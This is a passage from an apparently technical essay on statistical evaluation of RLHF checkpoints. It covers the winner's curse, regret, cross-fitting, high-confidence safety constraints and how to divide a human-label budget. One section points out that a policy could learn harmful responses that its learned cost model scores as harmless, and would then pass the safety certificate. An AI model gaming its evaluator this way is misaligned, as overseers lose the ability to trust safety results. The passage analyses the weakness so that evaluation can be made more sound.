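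Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate three quantities that a correction might aim to reduce. Suppose the winning checkpoint has a measured win rate of 62% and a true one of 57%, while the best available checkpoint has a true win rate of 59%. The measured rate is 5 points above the winner's true rate and 3 points above the best checkpoint's true rate. The 2-point gap between the two true rates is the regret, the amount lost by choosing the wrong checkpoint. Regret doesn't depend on the measured rate, so correcting that rate after the choice can't reduce it.

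Their simulations compared two treatments, with 20 to 100 participants in total. If the treatments are equally good and each has 50 participants, the winner's average is too high by about 0.08 standard deviations of the individual outcomes. No correction was best in every case. When the treatments were similar, cross-fitting gave the least biased estimate of the winner's value. This method selects a winner on one half of the data and estimates its value on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. When the treatments differed greatly, the uncorrected average did best, because the better treatment nearly always won. Choosing the treatment with the higher uncorrected average also kept regret lowest.

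Cross-fitting can be a problem for a team that must describe one checkpoint, because a different checkpoint can win on each half, and the average then describes neither. Berman and colleagues also warn that bias corrections usually increase variance, which can make it harder to tell whether a new version beats the existing one.

### What high-confidence safety training certifies

Some training methods include their own statistical guarantee. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) use preference labels to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness. They then train the policy to maximise the reward while keeping its average cost, plus a safety margin, below a threshold.

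The method then uses the cost model to score the policy's responses to held-out prompts, and computes an upper confidence limit for their average cost. If the limit is below the threshold, the method returns the policy. Otherwise, it reports that it found no solution. The theorem guarantees that the probability of returning a policy whose average cost exceeds the threshold is at most a level chosen in advance, such as 10%. It assumes that prompts after deployment come from the same population as the test prompts. It also assumes that the average cost over the test prompts is normally distributed or, if the method uses Hoeffding's inequality, that costs are bounded.

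The guarantee applies to the learned cost model's scores, and the test uses no human judgements. The policy was trained to satisfy that cost model, so its average cost is an own-model score. If the policy has learned to give harmful responses that the cost model scores as harmless, it will pass the test with high confidence.

The threshold is also hard to interpret. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, added terms to the cost model's training that pushed harmful responses towards higher costs and harmless ones towards lower costs. Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out and used the plain Bradley-Terry formula, whose zero point is arbitrary, so a cost of zero may not be the boundary between harmless and harmful.

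In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10%, no returned policy failed. The cost model defined failure here too. Even if the trials were fully independent, 30 successes would only show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 9.5%. GPT-4 provides some evidence from outside the cost model. On 100 prompts, it judged the new method's responses less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases and more harmful in 29, with 25 ties. That suggests an improvement over Safe RLHF but doesn't establish how often either policy produces harmful responses.

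If people supplied the scores, the same kind of test would give a guarantee about people's judgements. If raters find no harmful response on 300 random prompts, the team can be 95% confident that they would judge fewer than 1% of the policy's responses harmful. Even a policy with a true rate of 0.5% would pass this test only 22% of the time.

### Ten checkpoints and 5,000 labels

Consider a team that has ten checkpoints, can afford 5,000 human labels and wants to report the win rate of the checkpoint it releases. Suppose the checkpoints' true win rates are close to 50% and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points. The table compares three ways to divide the labels. The margins come from Hoeffding's inequality at 95% confidence, and the first margin has to hold for all ten checkpoints at once.

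| Labels per checkpoint for choosing | Labels for reporting | Winner's average lead over a typical checkpoint | Margin of the reported win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 3.7 points | 7.7 points |
| 295 | 2,050 | 3.3 points | 3.0 points |
| 150 | 3,500 | 2.7 points | 2.3 points |

The middle row is a sensible choice. Compared with using every label for selection, it lowers the true win rate by 0.4 points on average but cuts the margin by more than half. In the first row, the winner's measured win rate would also be about 2.1 points too high on average.

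The team labels 295 responses from each checkpoint, preferably on the same prompts so that easy or hard prompts affect all ten checkpoints equally. It could instead collect these 2,950 labels in rounds and drop weak checkpoints early. Once it has chosen a winner, it draws 2,050 new prompts and has people compare the winner's responses with the baseline's. If they prefer the winner 1,230 times, the reported win rate is 60%, with an interval from 57% to 63%, calculated without the labels used for selection.

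The reward model can narrow the interval slightly. Suppose it is also used to judge the winner's responses to 50,000 more prompts, and its judgements have a correlation of 0.41 with the human labels, as the proxy's did under best-of-64. The 2,050 labels then give about as much precision as 2,450 would alone, and the margin under the normal approximation falls from 2.2 points to 2.0. The same labels can also be used to estimate how far the reward model overrates the policy. If it ranks the policy's response first on 74% of the labelled prompts, the estimate is 14 points.

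These 2,050 labels support a reported result for only one policy. If the team dislikes that result and wants to try the runner-up, it needs another 2,050 labels on the runner-up's responses. Because the team will be tempted to report the better result, both intervals must then hold simultaneously, which raises the margin for each from 3.0 points to 3.3.
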